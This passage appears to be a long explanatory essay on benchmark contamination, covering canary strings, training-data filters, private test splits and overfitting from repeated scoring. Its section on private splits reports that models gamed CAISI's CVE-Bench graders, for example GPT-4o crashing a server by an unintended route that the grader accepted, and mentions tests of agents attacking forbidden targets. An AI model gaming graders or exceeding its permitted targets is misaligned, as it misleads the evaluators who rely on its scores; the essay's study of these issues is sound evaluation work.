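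They also calculate that the canary has about a 1.9 × 10⁻³⁴ chance of appearing at any given position in random text. This figure greatly understates the risk because it treats all 28 characters as random. A model could write the first 22 after reading a single article about the benchmark. Only the last six are hard to guess, so a model that knows the format has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of producing the exact canary by luck.

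That isn't reassuring, because the detector allows up to four wrong digits. If a model wrote the readable part correctly and made up the six digits, it would get at least two right, enough for a match, about 5% of the time. The control strings don't rule out this kind of false alarm, because none of them came close to containing the readable part. Morla and colleagues could fix the problem by using a longer identifier. With 32 hexadecimal digits, a string with four wrong would still have 28 right, which is too many to be chance.

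The detector could also easily miss a contaminated model. In the benchmark's standard format, the model answers with a yes or no and a number, and the record has no free-text field, so a model that had memorized the canary would have almost nowhere to write it. Asking each model for the string directly would at least give it the opportunity. Morla and colleagues make only modest claims for their detector and call the canary "a tripwire, not a contamination test".

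### Which tasks leaked?

*AgentFairBench* has public tasks and a private split. The paper is inconsistent about which tasks carry the canary. According to one passage, both groups do. According to two others, only the private tasks do, so that the public ones can serve as clean text for measuring false alarms. In either case, the canary is printed in the public repository.

Morla and colleagues argue that if a model reproduces the canary even though its developers never had access to the repository, the private tasks must have leaked. The logic is sound, but the condition is nearly impossible to verify. Anyone who crawls the web has access to a public repository, and an outsider can't inspect the training data to confirm that a developer excluded it. A model that reproduces this canary most likely got it from the public page.

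The evaluator can learn more if she uses different strings in different places, although some of these choices make filtering harder.

| Design of the string | Can developers filter with it? | What a correct completion suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a string that many benchmarks share | Yes, even if they don't know the suite | If the model recites only the shared part, it saw some page from a large family |
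| One string for the suite's public and private tasks | Yes | The model saw something from the suite or about it |
| A secret string that appears only in private tasks | No, unless the evaluator discloses it | Private material leaked |
| A different secret string for each company that receives the tasks | No, unless the evaluator discloses it | One particular company's copy leaked |

A secret canary can reveal a leak but can't prevent one, because developers can't search for a string that nobody has disclosed. It makes sense to put both a public and a secret canary in private tasks. The public string lets developers discard the tasks if they turn up in a crawl, and the secret one shows where a leak came from. The evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret string in advance, so she could later prove that she hadn't made it up after seeing the model's answer.

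### Why a correct completion doesn't prove that the model learned the tasks

A model can learn a canary from pages that contain no benchmark tasks. People quote canaries in articles about contamination, in forum posts about testing for canaries, and at the top of essays they want developers to leave out of training data. Better-known strings appear on more of these pages, and BIG-bench's string is the best known.

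Even if the model did train on the suite, it probably memorised the canary better than any other part. If each of a suite's 200 tasks has five files that carry the string, one copy of the suite contains the string 1,000 times but each reference solution only once. When Carlini and colleagues trained a small translation model on 100,000 sentence pairs, four copies of a planted secret were enough for complete memorisation. A model could therefore reproduce the canary perfectly without having memorised anything useful about the calendar bug.

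A correct completion still shows that at least one document containing the string got through the developer's filter, so others probably did too. If the string comes from a widely copied suite, some of those documents may well have contained tasks. To find out whether the model learned them, the evaluator has to test the model's knowledge of the tasks directly.

### Why a failed completion doesn't prove that the tasks stayed out

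The string often gets lost when people copy a task. Someone turning a suite into a dataset may keep only the bug report and the gold patch and drop the comment that held the canary. Software that cleans web pages may remove a line that appears at the top of every file. A contestant who posts a walkthrough has no reason to include the string, and neither does someone who translates a task or describes it from memory. A transcript contains the string only if the agent opened a file that had it.

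Even when a transcript contains the canary, a model may learn the solution from it without learning the string. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned language models on records that each included a secret code. In one example, a rough email contained a four-digit code and a polished rewrite repeated it. The training scored the model only on its reply, the rewrite, and gave it the rough email as context.

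When the code was visible in the context, the models learned to copy it but couldn't recall it once the researchers removed it, even after many repetitions in training. When the researchers hid the code from the models in the context but left it in the reply, the models had to predict it from the rest of the email and could later recall it reliably.

A canary in an agent's transcript would normally appear in a file that the agent had opened. A developer who trains only on the agent's own words and commands would treat that file as context, so a model trained on successful transcripts for an entire suite might learn the solutions but not the canary. This is an extrapolation, because Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test agents. If it holds, canaries are least reliable for successful transcripts, the kind of leaked material that probably helps an agent most.

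Whether a model memorises a string also depends on how it was trained, which outsiders usually don't know. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Even 10,000 copies among more than a billion sequences produced an exposure of only about 10, far too low to extract the string. In another experiment, they trained many versions of one model on data containing the same canary five times, using different training settings for each version. They could extract the canary from the most accurate version, but others of similar accuracy memorised it much less. These were small models of an older design, so the numbers don't apply to current systems, but there is little reason to think memorisation has become easy to predict.

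Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary's exposure can depend on the other canaries in the training data. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture in which some canaries appeared twice and others up to 64 times. The canaries that appeared twice had exposures well above chance, but this signal disappeared when every canary appeared only twice. A few copies late in training could also leave a stronger trace than many more copies earlier on. An evaluator therefore can't say that a model would have completed her string if the string had appeared in the training data, say, fifty times.

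Whether a model prints a canary also depends on how the request is worded, and a developer could train the model to refuse such requests. When the weights are public, measuring exposure avoids both problems because it uses the model's probabilities instead of its printed output. It can't detect leaked copies that lacked the string.

### Models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench canary: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The reports are informal, but this matters less than it would for a benchmark score, because a single correct completion without web access is enough to show that a model has seen a string this long. The last two models date from November 2025, so the list is evidence of how developers filtered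 their data up to then, and their practice may have changed since.

The results for Claude are puzzling because Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters out documents with canaries. The essay doesn't explain how the string got into Opus 4.5. One innocent possibility is that some page printed it with a line break or a missing hyphen. A search for the exact string would then miss it, but a model might still learn it.

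Dave Orr, who works on AI products at Google, confirmed that the company doesn't filter Gemini's training data for canary strings. Google instead searches the data for the contents of evaluations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025).

### Is matching the questions a better filter?

The essay argues that Google's method is weaker because it might keep three kinds of document that Google would want to exclude: benchmarks that nobody at Google thought to list, blog posts that show a model's reasoning on benchmark problems, and a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds. It claims that Google can't easily remove these without canaries.

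A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, evidently Orr, replied that Google's filter is the stronger of the two. It looks for text that includes benchmark questions, so it should catch both the hummingbird discussion and the blog posts whether or not they carry a canary. He said this was the whole reason for Google's approach. He didn't claim the filter was perfect or say anything about other companies' models.

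Orr has the stronger argument about hummingbirds. Ornithologists discussing a question are very unlikely to paste a canary into their thread, so a filter that searches only for canaries would keep the thread. A filter that matches the text of the question would catch the thread if someone had quoted the question there. More generally, most of the ways a canary gets lost in copying don't affect a filter that recognises the task itself.

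The critic is right about benchmarks that Google didn't list. A developer needs a copy of the questions to match them, and there are too many small suites for anyone to collect them all. A search for the BIG-bench string catches every suite that extends it, including suites that appear after the developer has written the filter. An evaluator with private tasks may not want to hand over the questions at all, but she can give a developer a canary without revealing anything about the tasks.

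Google's filter might catch some of the blog posts and miss others. A post about a maths problem usually quotes the problem, so the filter would catch it. A post about an agent task might contain only the agent's commands and final patch, because the instructions are uninteresting and the environment is too big to print. A filter that searches for the instructions would miss that post, but one that searches for a canary string would catch it if the writer had remembered to include the string.

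The two filters miss different documents, so the obvious policy is to use both. Orr said he would if the decision were his, and Mowshowitz agrees. Mowshowitz would also consider excluding any document with a canary, even one that isn't a copy of a benchmark, because it might contain other material relevant to an evaluation.

Google's choice has another drawback, regardless of which filter is stronger. Gemini could recite the BIG-bench string whether Google's filter removed every benchmark question or failed badly, because pages that quote the string without any questions would remain either way. Outsiders therefore can't use the completion test to judge how well Google filters its data, and have to rely on Orr's account. If Google also filtered out pages containing the string, a correct completion would again be a sign that something had gone wrong. Google would lose some harmless pages about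 AI evaluation, which seems a minor loss.

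## Filtering evaluation tasks out of training data

A developer can filter training data by searching for canary strings and for the tasks themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) describes doing both, with three automatic filters followed by a manual search.

The first filter removes any document that contains exact copies of five or more question-answer pairs from a test. Anthropic considers it effective against leaked multiple-choice tests but doesn't explain why the threshold is five. A lower threshold would probably remove many unrelated pages, since a short question and its answer can appear in any quiz. However, the filter keeps pages with four pairs, and fifty of those could hold all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test on which Anthropic reports scores.

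The second filter is for longer tasks, which web pages rarely reproduce in full. It lists every run of 20 consecutive tokens (a 20-gram) in each training document and each evaluation, and drops any document whose 20-grams overlap by more than 40% with those of any evaluation.

The third filter searches for the BIG-bench and Alignment Research Center canary strings. When it finds one, it drops the document or the whole collection the document belongs to. Dropping the collection matters for code repositories, where the string may appear only on the front page.

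Finally, Anthropic searched the remaining data for descriptions, questions, answers and fragments of the benchmarks whose results it reports. It found low contamination for many of these benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, but gave no figures.

Anthropic built the first filter from evaluations it runs itself. If Anthropic has never run an outside evaluator's suite, that evaluator can probably rely only on her canary string.

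### Working out the overlap

Suppose the complaint about the calendar library is 119 tokens long. A text of *n* tokens contains *n* − 19 runs of 20 tokens, so the complaint contains 100. Changing one token breaks every run that includes it, which can be as many as 20. If someone copies the complaint but changes the 20th, 40th and 60th tokens, the first 60 runs no longer match, but the other 40 do. The overlap is exactly 40%, and the filter drops only documents above 40%, so the copy stays in the training data with 116 of its 119 tokens unchanged.

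Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 40% is a share of the task's runs or of the document's. The two shares are equal when the document is as long as the task, but can differ greatly when the document is longer.

| Document | Matching runs | Share of the complaint's runs | Share of the document's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Copy with token 60 changed | 80 | 80% | 80% |
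| Copy with tokens 20, 40 and 60 changed | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Complete paraphrase | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Exact copy inside a forum page of 1,019 tokens | 100 | 100% | 10% |

If the filter uses the document's runs, it keeps a forum page that quotes the whole complaint and then explains the fix.

Either way, the filter misses paraphrases. The original user might write that a weekly meeting moves by an hour when the clocks change, while someone else might write, "since summer time started, my Monday call shows up at ten instead of nine". Both describe the same fault, but they have no three-word sequence in common.

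A filter can miss copied code even when nobody has reworded it. If the nine-line patch has about nine tokens per line, or 81 in total, it gives 62 runs of 20 tokens, and each run includes the start of at least two lines. If a formatting tool then replaces the spaces at the start of each line with tabs, no run matches, although the program behaves exactly as before. Something similar happens when a suite stores the gold patch as a list of changes, with a plus sign before each new line. The library's own file has the same lines without the plus signs, so a naive comparison finds no overlap with the patch.

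A developer can remove spaces and plus signs before comparing texts. Anthropic doesn't mention doing this, and it acknowledges that formatting differences let some evaluation documents through the filter.

### The AIME questions that got through

Anthropic found that reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers for the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, were still in the training data after targeted efforts to remove them.

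One clue was an answer that didn't follow from the model's working. The question asked for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025, expressed as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and then for *m* + *n*. The 15 divisors have 32,768 subsets. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 with the required property, but then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded. The numerator and denominator of the resulting fraction, 27,903/32,768, add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that they add up to 237.

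The correct answer is 237. The fraction should have been 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237.

Anthropic thinks this suggests memorisation. Going by the transcript alone, the model could also have worked out the right fraction without writing it down. Memorisation is more likely because Anthropic then found the solutions in the training data. Neither finding shows how many AIME answers the model recalled, so the effect on its score is unknown. Anthropic reported 99.79% on the 2025 AIME for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that contamination may have inflated the figure.

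Reworded test questions are worth removing from training data. Opoku and Banahene trained on the original questions, tested on paraphrases, and found that much of the benefit of a leak can carry over to different wording. There is no obvious reason why training on paraphrases and testing on the originals would help much less.

As a remedy, Anthropic suggests that people who write public evaluations put canaries in them, and that people who run the evaluations put canaries in the models' responses. Canaries in responses would be particularly useful for agent transcripts, but this depends on everyone who posts a transcript including a canary.

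### Why agent tasks are harder to filter

A developer can delete the AIME solutions and lose very little, because there is plenty of other mathematics to train on. Removing the nine-line repair to the calendar library would do more harm, because programmers want a coding model to know the libraries they use. The repair is in every later version of `recurrence.py` and in every project that copied the file, so the developer would have to train only on versions from before it and would lose all the later improvements. The same is true of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

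A more practical approach would be to remove the bug reports and the pages that discuss each repair, but keep the code. The training data would still contain the corrected calculation, but only as a few lines in a large file, with nothing to connect them to the bug report. This should reduce the benefit of exposure without eliminating it.

Security tasks have the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which agents try to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra was given the description and patch for a 2023 flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to take control of the program. A filter built from the task's text would not have targeted material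 about the second flaw. Security researchers publish such material for others to learn from, and a human attacker might well have remembered it too.

Transcripts are hard to filter because so little of their text comes from the task. Suppose an agent's transcript is 30,000 tokens long and quotes the complaint in full. Only 100 of its 29,981 runs of 20 tokens match the complaint, or 0.3%. As a share of the complaint's runs, the overlap is 100%, but it drops to zero if whoever posted the transcript left out the instructions. Searching for the reference solution may not help, because an agent's solution can share very little text with it, as the test files in *SWE Atlas* did.

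Transcripts also reach developers directly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure form for the European Union, states that the company may train on individuals' sessions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Someone who runs a public suite through a personal Codex account could therefore give OpenAI worked solutions without posting them anywhere.

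Training environments are the hardest case for a text filter. A developer might build an environment in which a hotel's booking program shifts check-in times when the clocks change. The agent would practise the same diagnosis and kind of repair as in the calendar task, but the two tasks would have no 20-token run in common. Anthropic describes scanning its training corpus but doesn't explain whether its filters also cover its reinforcement learning environments, where they would still find only copied wording.

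For environments like these, knowing how the developer separated training from testing is more informative. OpenAI gives two examples in its Astra card. The first tests whether an agent stuck on a very hard hacking task attacks an easier but forbidden target. OpenAI states that it did not build training environments to target this test, although it did penalise cheating in other training tasks. The second tests resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI generated half of these prompts with an attacking model that it hadn't used to produce training data. If Astra had only learned to recognise the training attackers' habits, it should have done worse on that half.

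### What developers disclose

Anthropic's later cards contain less about filtering than the one for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic referred readers back to the earlier description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has no section on decontamination. Its account of the training data mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't specify whether these general methods remove evaluation tasks. Anthropic may well still use the 2025 procedure. For some tests of Opus 5, it relied on recent material instead, such as 49 mathematics problems from June 2026, a month after the model's knowledge cutoff.

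Anthropic also left MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, out of the card for Claude Mythos Preview because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination, according to *Section 6*, a set of outside notes on the card. According to companion notes on contamination, Anthropic had filtered images by perceptual hash, a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. This is like allowing partial matches when filtering text, but some leakage remained.

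OpenAI discloses less about filtering. In the training data section of the Astra card, it mentions a processing pipeline and gives reducing personal information as one of its purposes. The European form is more specific. It lists measures against low-quality, unsafe, duplicated, personal and illegal material, and against websites known for piracy, but none for filtering out evaluation tasks. This omission is weak evidence about what OpenAI does, because the form has no question about them. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the form's optional box for other information about data processing.

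According to Dave Orr, Google also searches for the text of benchmark questions. Its filter will miss the same paraphrases that Anthropic's filters missed unless it also matches by meaning.

### The cost of removing too much

Loosening the filter to catch missed copies, with shorter runs or a lower threshold, also removes documents the developer wants to keep. Suppose a task file is 300 tokens long and begins with a 150-token software licence. If the filter compares runs of 20 tokens, the licence accounts for 131 of the file's 281 runs, or 47%. A filter that measures overlap as a share of the task's runs, with a threshold below 47%, will drop every document that contains the licence, including a large amount of good open-source code. The developer can exclude licences from the comparison, but then has to do the same for standard imports, configuration files and anything else programmers routinely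 copy.

Filtering by meaning would catch the paraphrased complaint, but probably also many unrelated discussions of clocks and calendars. A model trained without those discussions might do worse on the calendar task because it knows less about time zones. Its score would be free of contamination, but the model would be less useful.

The burden of filtering falls on the developer, while much of the benefit goes to people who want to compare models. A company that filters thoroughly may publish lower scores than a competitor that doesn't, and buyers will see only the scores.

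### Outsiders have to take the filter on trust

People outside a company usually can't search its training data, so they can't check the company's description of it, which may be wrong. The first version of the Claude Opus 4.5 card stated that Anthropic had trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, and it included a chart of the model's scores on the public test set. Anthropic corrected the card on 24 November 2025. It had trained on a reshuffled mixture of both public sets, so it replaced the chart with scores on semi-private tasks that it hadn't trained on.

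Official testers are not much better able to tell whether contamination has affected a result. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra does mathematics without writing out its reasoning and estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could say only that there was some chance contamination had inflated the estimate.

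Canary strings offer a limited way to check whether filtering worked. Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string even though, according to its system card, Anthropic was filtering for it, so at least one document containing the string got past the filter.

Developers could make their filters easier to judge without releasing any training data. They could publish the exact overlap formula and the number of documents each filter removed for each benchmark. They could also plant reworded tasks in the data and report how many the filters catch. An auditor with access to the data could repeat this test with tasks the developer hasn't seen.

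## Private test splits and their limits

A filter protects a suite only if the developer runs it well, which outsiders can't check. A private split gives the evaluator more control, because crawlers can't collect tasks she never publishes. She still has to keep them secret while she uses them.

### How a private evaluation runs

Suppose the evaluator who wrote the calendar task has 99 others, all unpublished and stored on her own server. To test a company's model, she starts a fresh copy of the first task's environment on that server and sends the instructions to the company's interface. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the word "recurrence". Her software runs the command, sends back the output and waits for the next one. When the model stops, the grader runs its tests on the library and records a pass or a fail. After all 100 tasks, she publishes only the overall pass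 rate, say 54%.

If the developer hosts the model during a private test, the developer receives everything the agent reads. The evaluator can avoid this by getting the whole agent, including the model, from the developer and running it on a machine with no internet connection. The developer then receives only the score.

### Three designs

SWE-bench Pro is a suite of 1,865 software tasks from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the suite into three sets, and Scale AI's launch announcement, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), gives the same counts.

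| Set | Tasks | Where the code comes from | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scores only |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Neither |

The held-out tasks mirror the public ones, so if a model does much better on the public set, its developer probably trained or tuned it on that set. But the held-out repositories are also open source. A model may have been trained on the fixes for both sets, in which case both scores would be too high and comparing them would not reveal the contamination. The commercial set protects against this because its code was never public. However, startup code may be harder to work on, so a lower score on the commercial set could reflect either harder tasks or contamination in the other sets.

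For the two open-source sets, Deng and colleagues chose repositories with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expect AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This protection depends on how company lawyers respond, because a licence doesn't prevent a crawler from collecting the code.

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its hidden tasks by who will receive them. ARC-AGI-2, its second set of grid puzzles, has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 each of public evaluation, semi-private and private tasks. The Foundation sends the semi-private tasks to companies' models. Entrants in its competition instead submit a program, which runs without internet access for at most 12 hours on four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

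This keeps the tasks secret but restricts which models can enter. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that under these limits Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, can generate about 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or 62,000 for each test input. That is enough for one long attempt at every puzzle, but not for the second attempt that the rules allow. The largest commercial models would not fit on the cards, even if their owners agreed to submit them.

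The Foundation has also changed the purpose of its public tasks. It used to treat a system as overfitted if its public and semi-private scores differed by more than 10 points (*ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). This was a rough test because the two sets were not equally hard; *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that people had generally found the first version's public evaluation tasks easier than the private ones. In the newest version, which consists of interactive environments, the public set is only a demonstration and deliberately omits some of what the private set tests (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Developers therefore gain less from tuning on the public set, but a gap between public and private scores no longer indicates overfitting, because the private tasks are meant to be different.

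CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack servers that run software with known vulnerabilities. This version contains some of the public tasks and some private ones. METR, a nonprofit that estimates time horizons, also mixes public and private tasks.

Models gamed the graders in CAISI's suite even though it was private. In one task, GPT-4o was asked to send a specially written request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It instead sent an endless stream of random data, which also took the server down, and the grader accepted this. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. CVE-Bench's developers later closed some loopholes in the public version, and CAISI planned to adopt their changes. Evaluators who keep their whole suite secret have to find such faults without outside help.

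### Public and private scores for the same models

Scale has run several models on both the public and commercial sets of SWE-bench Pro. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, copied both leaderboards on 14 September 2026. Scale had run four of the models with the same agent software, mini-swe-agent, on both sets.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 |
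| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 |

All four models scored lower on the commercial code than on the public set, and their ranking changed. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 7 points on the public set but trailed it by almost 4 on the commercial one. If the commercial tasks were harder by the same amount for every model, the drops in score should be similar. They varied, but part of that variation is probably chance, because the commercial scores have margins of error of about 6 points. Some agents may also have raised their public scores by reading the fix in the repository's version history. The drops are therefore poor estimates of contamination.

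Comparing scores from different runs can make the gap between public and commercial scores look far larger. Morph's table gives Claude Sonnet 4 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial one, a drop of almost 34 points. But Scale AI had earlier listed the same model at 17.7% on the public set, which makes the drop less than 9 points. The higher public score seems to come from a later run with looser limits. According to Scale Labs' current leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, some runs had a cost cap and a 50-turn limit, while the others had no cost cap and up to 250 turns.

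Scores also depend on the agent software. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran models on the public tasks with a plain command-line agent and again with OpenAI's Codex. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scores 50.5% with the command-line agent and 54.7% with Codex, while the smaller GPT-5.4 nano scores 37.4% and 52.1%. The 14.7-point difference for nano is within about a point of the largest gap in the table above.

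The newest models score close to 100% on the public tasks. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% on a revised public set of 642 tasks. Scale released this set after complaints about the original, including an OpenAI audit that estimated about 30% of the original tasks were broken. Morph's September copy of the commercial leaderboard has no entry for either model. Nobody outside Scale can tell how well the two models would score on code they have never read.

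*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.1% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Its developers had tuned it on the public tasks, and they take the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. That is reasonable, but with 120 tasks each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true gap could still be 10 points.

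### What the model's provider learns

After a test, a closed model's provider also has the agent's attempt at every task. The attempts that passed are working answers, although the provider doesn't know which ones they are. Its staff could also solve the hard problems that the model failed and add them to the training data.

Training on a private suite on purpose would be cheating, but it could also happen by accident. One team's software might store all customer traffic, and another team might later train on it without knowing that it includes the suite.

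To limit this risk, Scale has a rule on its index page that a model can appear on its leaderboards only the first time the model's organisation encounters the prompts. Scale does not seem to apply the rule strictly to the commercial set, because Morph's copy includes models that OpenAI and Anthropic released months after their earlier models had taken the same test. Whether the test was still private for the later models depended on what the companies had done with the traffic from the earlier runs.

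Evaluators have three ways to reduce the risk. The easiest is a retention agreement, in which the provider promises not to store the traffic, or to delete it soon afterwards. This makes an accidental leak less likely, but evaluators can't check whether the provider keeps its promise. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that they must trust the provider not to change its policy and every researcher who handles the tasks to follow the procedure without error. For example, a colleague could expose a task by trying it through a personal account that the agreement doesn't cover.

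She could also run the model on her own machines. This solves the problem for an open-weight model, because she can download it, disconnect the network and delete everything afterwards. A company with a closed model would have to give her its weights, which are its most valuable secret, and she would need expensive hardware to run them.

Secure hardware could in principle protect both the evaluator's tasks and the company's weights. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. They also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software they have loaded. The evaluator would check the attestation, then encrypt her tasks so that only that software could read them. The company would supply its weights in the same way, and the software would release only the score.

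She would still need someone to inspect the software, since an attestation only identifies a program and doesn't show that the program can be trusted. The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from such processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a company has if the test runs in its own data centre. Even so, secure hardware would be a real improvement on a promise, because leaking the test would require a deliberate break-in rather than just carelessness.

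### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A company can also obtain private tasks by paying for them. The best-known case is the dispute over FrontierMath, although it is a mathematics benchmark rather than an agent task suite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, announced it in November 2024 as a collection of original, mostly unpublished problems that could take specialists hours or days. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that announcement.

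In January 2025, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong complained that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open, and that its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

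Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This didn't settle whether OpenAI's score was legitimate, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch used a larger set of problems and probably less computing power.

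After the complaint, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. For 50 of these, Epoch would give OpenAI the problem statements but not the solutions. Holding back only the solutions is fairly weak protection. OpenAI could no longer train on Epoch's answers by accident, but it could still hire mathematicians to solve the problems or write similar ones for practice.

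Epoch held back more when it added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, later in 2025. It published two of them, gave OpenAI 28 with their solutions, and kept the other 20 to itself. In early 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI owned and 10 of the 20 it had never received. If OpenAI had trained on its copies, the model should have done better on those 28. This is better evidence than a verbal promise, although the numbers are small, the two groups may not be equally hard, and the result concerns a later model than o3.

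Owning the problems would have been useful to OpenAI even if it never trained on them, because a company that can run a test whenever it likes can compare versions of its model and announce the one that scores highest.

### How repeated testing overfits to secret tasks

A developer can tune an agent to private tasks without seeing them, because every score gives the developer some information about them. Suppose a developer submits an agent to 100 private tasks twice, once with a web browser and once without, and the score falls from 54% to 40%. The developer then knows that roughly 14 of the tasks need a browser, allowing for some variation between runs, and can work on improving how the agent uses one.

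*ARC-AGI-2* describes the same problem on a larger scale. The Foundation used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions between 2020 and 2024 and estimates that these produced 10,000 scores. One score reveals very little about the tasks, but teams could compare thousands of them to work out which changes suited those particular tasks.

Luck also raises the best score when developers learn nothing at all, as with the twenty equally able versions whose best score was about 9 points too high. Suppose developers instead submit 200 agents, again with a true 50% chance on each of 100 tasks and so a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 200 independent scores is on average 2.75 standard errors too high, so

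expected best score ≈ 50% + 2.75 × 5 points ≈ 64%

The winner's score is 14 points higher than its true level. The next table gives the expected excess for other numbers of submissions and for suites the size of SWE-bench Pro's commercial and held-out sets.

| Submissions | 100 tasks | 276 tasks | 858 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 8 points | 5 points |
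| 10,000 | 19 points | 12 points | 7 points |

Going from 20 submissions to 10,000 only doubles the excess, so adding tasks helps more than limiting submissions. The figures are also close to a worst case because real submissions are not independent. Twenty versions of one agent mostly pass and fail the same tasks, so one of them is less likely to get an unusually high score by luck.

Testing the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it corrects for this kind of luck. Its expected score on those tasks is 50%. According to Chollet and colleagues, the ARC-AGI-2 competition does this by using semi-private tasks for the leaderboard during the contest and private tasks for the final scores.

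The error in private test scores can grow much faster when developers use each score to design the next submission. If they fix *k* submissions in advance and test them on *n* tasks, the largest error is typically around √(ln *k* / *n*). If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the worst case is around √(*k* / *n*). With 200 submissions and 100 tasks, this worst-case bound is above 100%, so it no longer limits the error.

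In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. Each record had 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst could check how strongly each feature correlated with the label in either set, but could not look at the held-out records. The analyst kept about 500 features whose correlations were fairly strong and had the same sign in both sets, and combined them into a predictor. It scored 63% on the held-out records, although no predictor's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

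### Two ways to give away less

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits what each answer reveals. For an agent suite, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits an agent, and the evaluator scores it on both the public and the private tasks.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which she varies slightly at random, she returns the public score. The developer learns almost nothing new about the private tasks.
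3. If they differ by more, she returns the private score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, she stops using the private tasks.

The random noise ensures that no single private task has much influence on what the developer sees, so the developer can't tune an agent to it. Dwork and colleagues prove that every answer is then probably within a chosen error *τ* of the true rate, as long as the number of private tasks is at least roughly

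*n* ≈ (ln *m* / *τ*²) × √*B*

*m* is the number of submissions and *B* is the budget, and the formula leaves out constants and smaller factors. The required number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so a large holdout can support a very large number of submissions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

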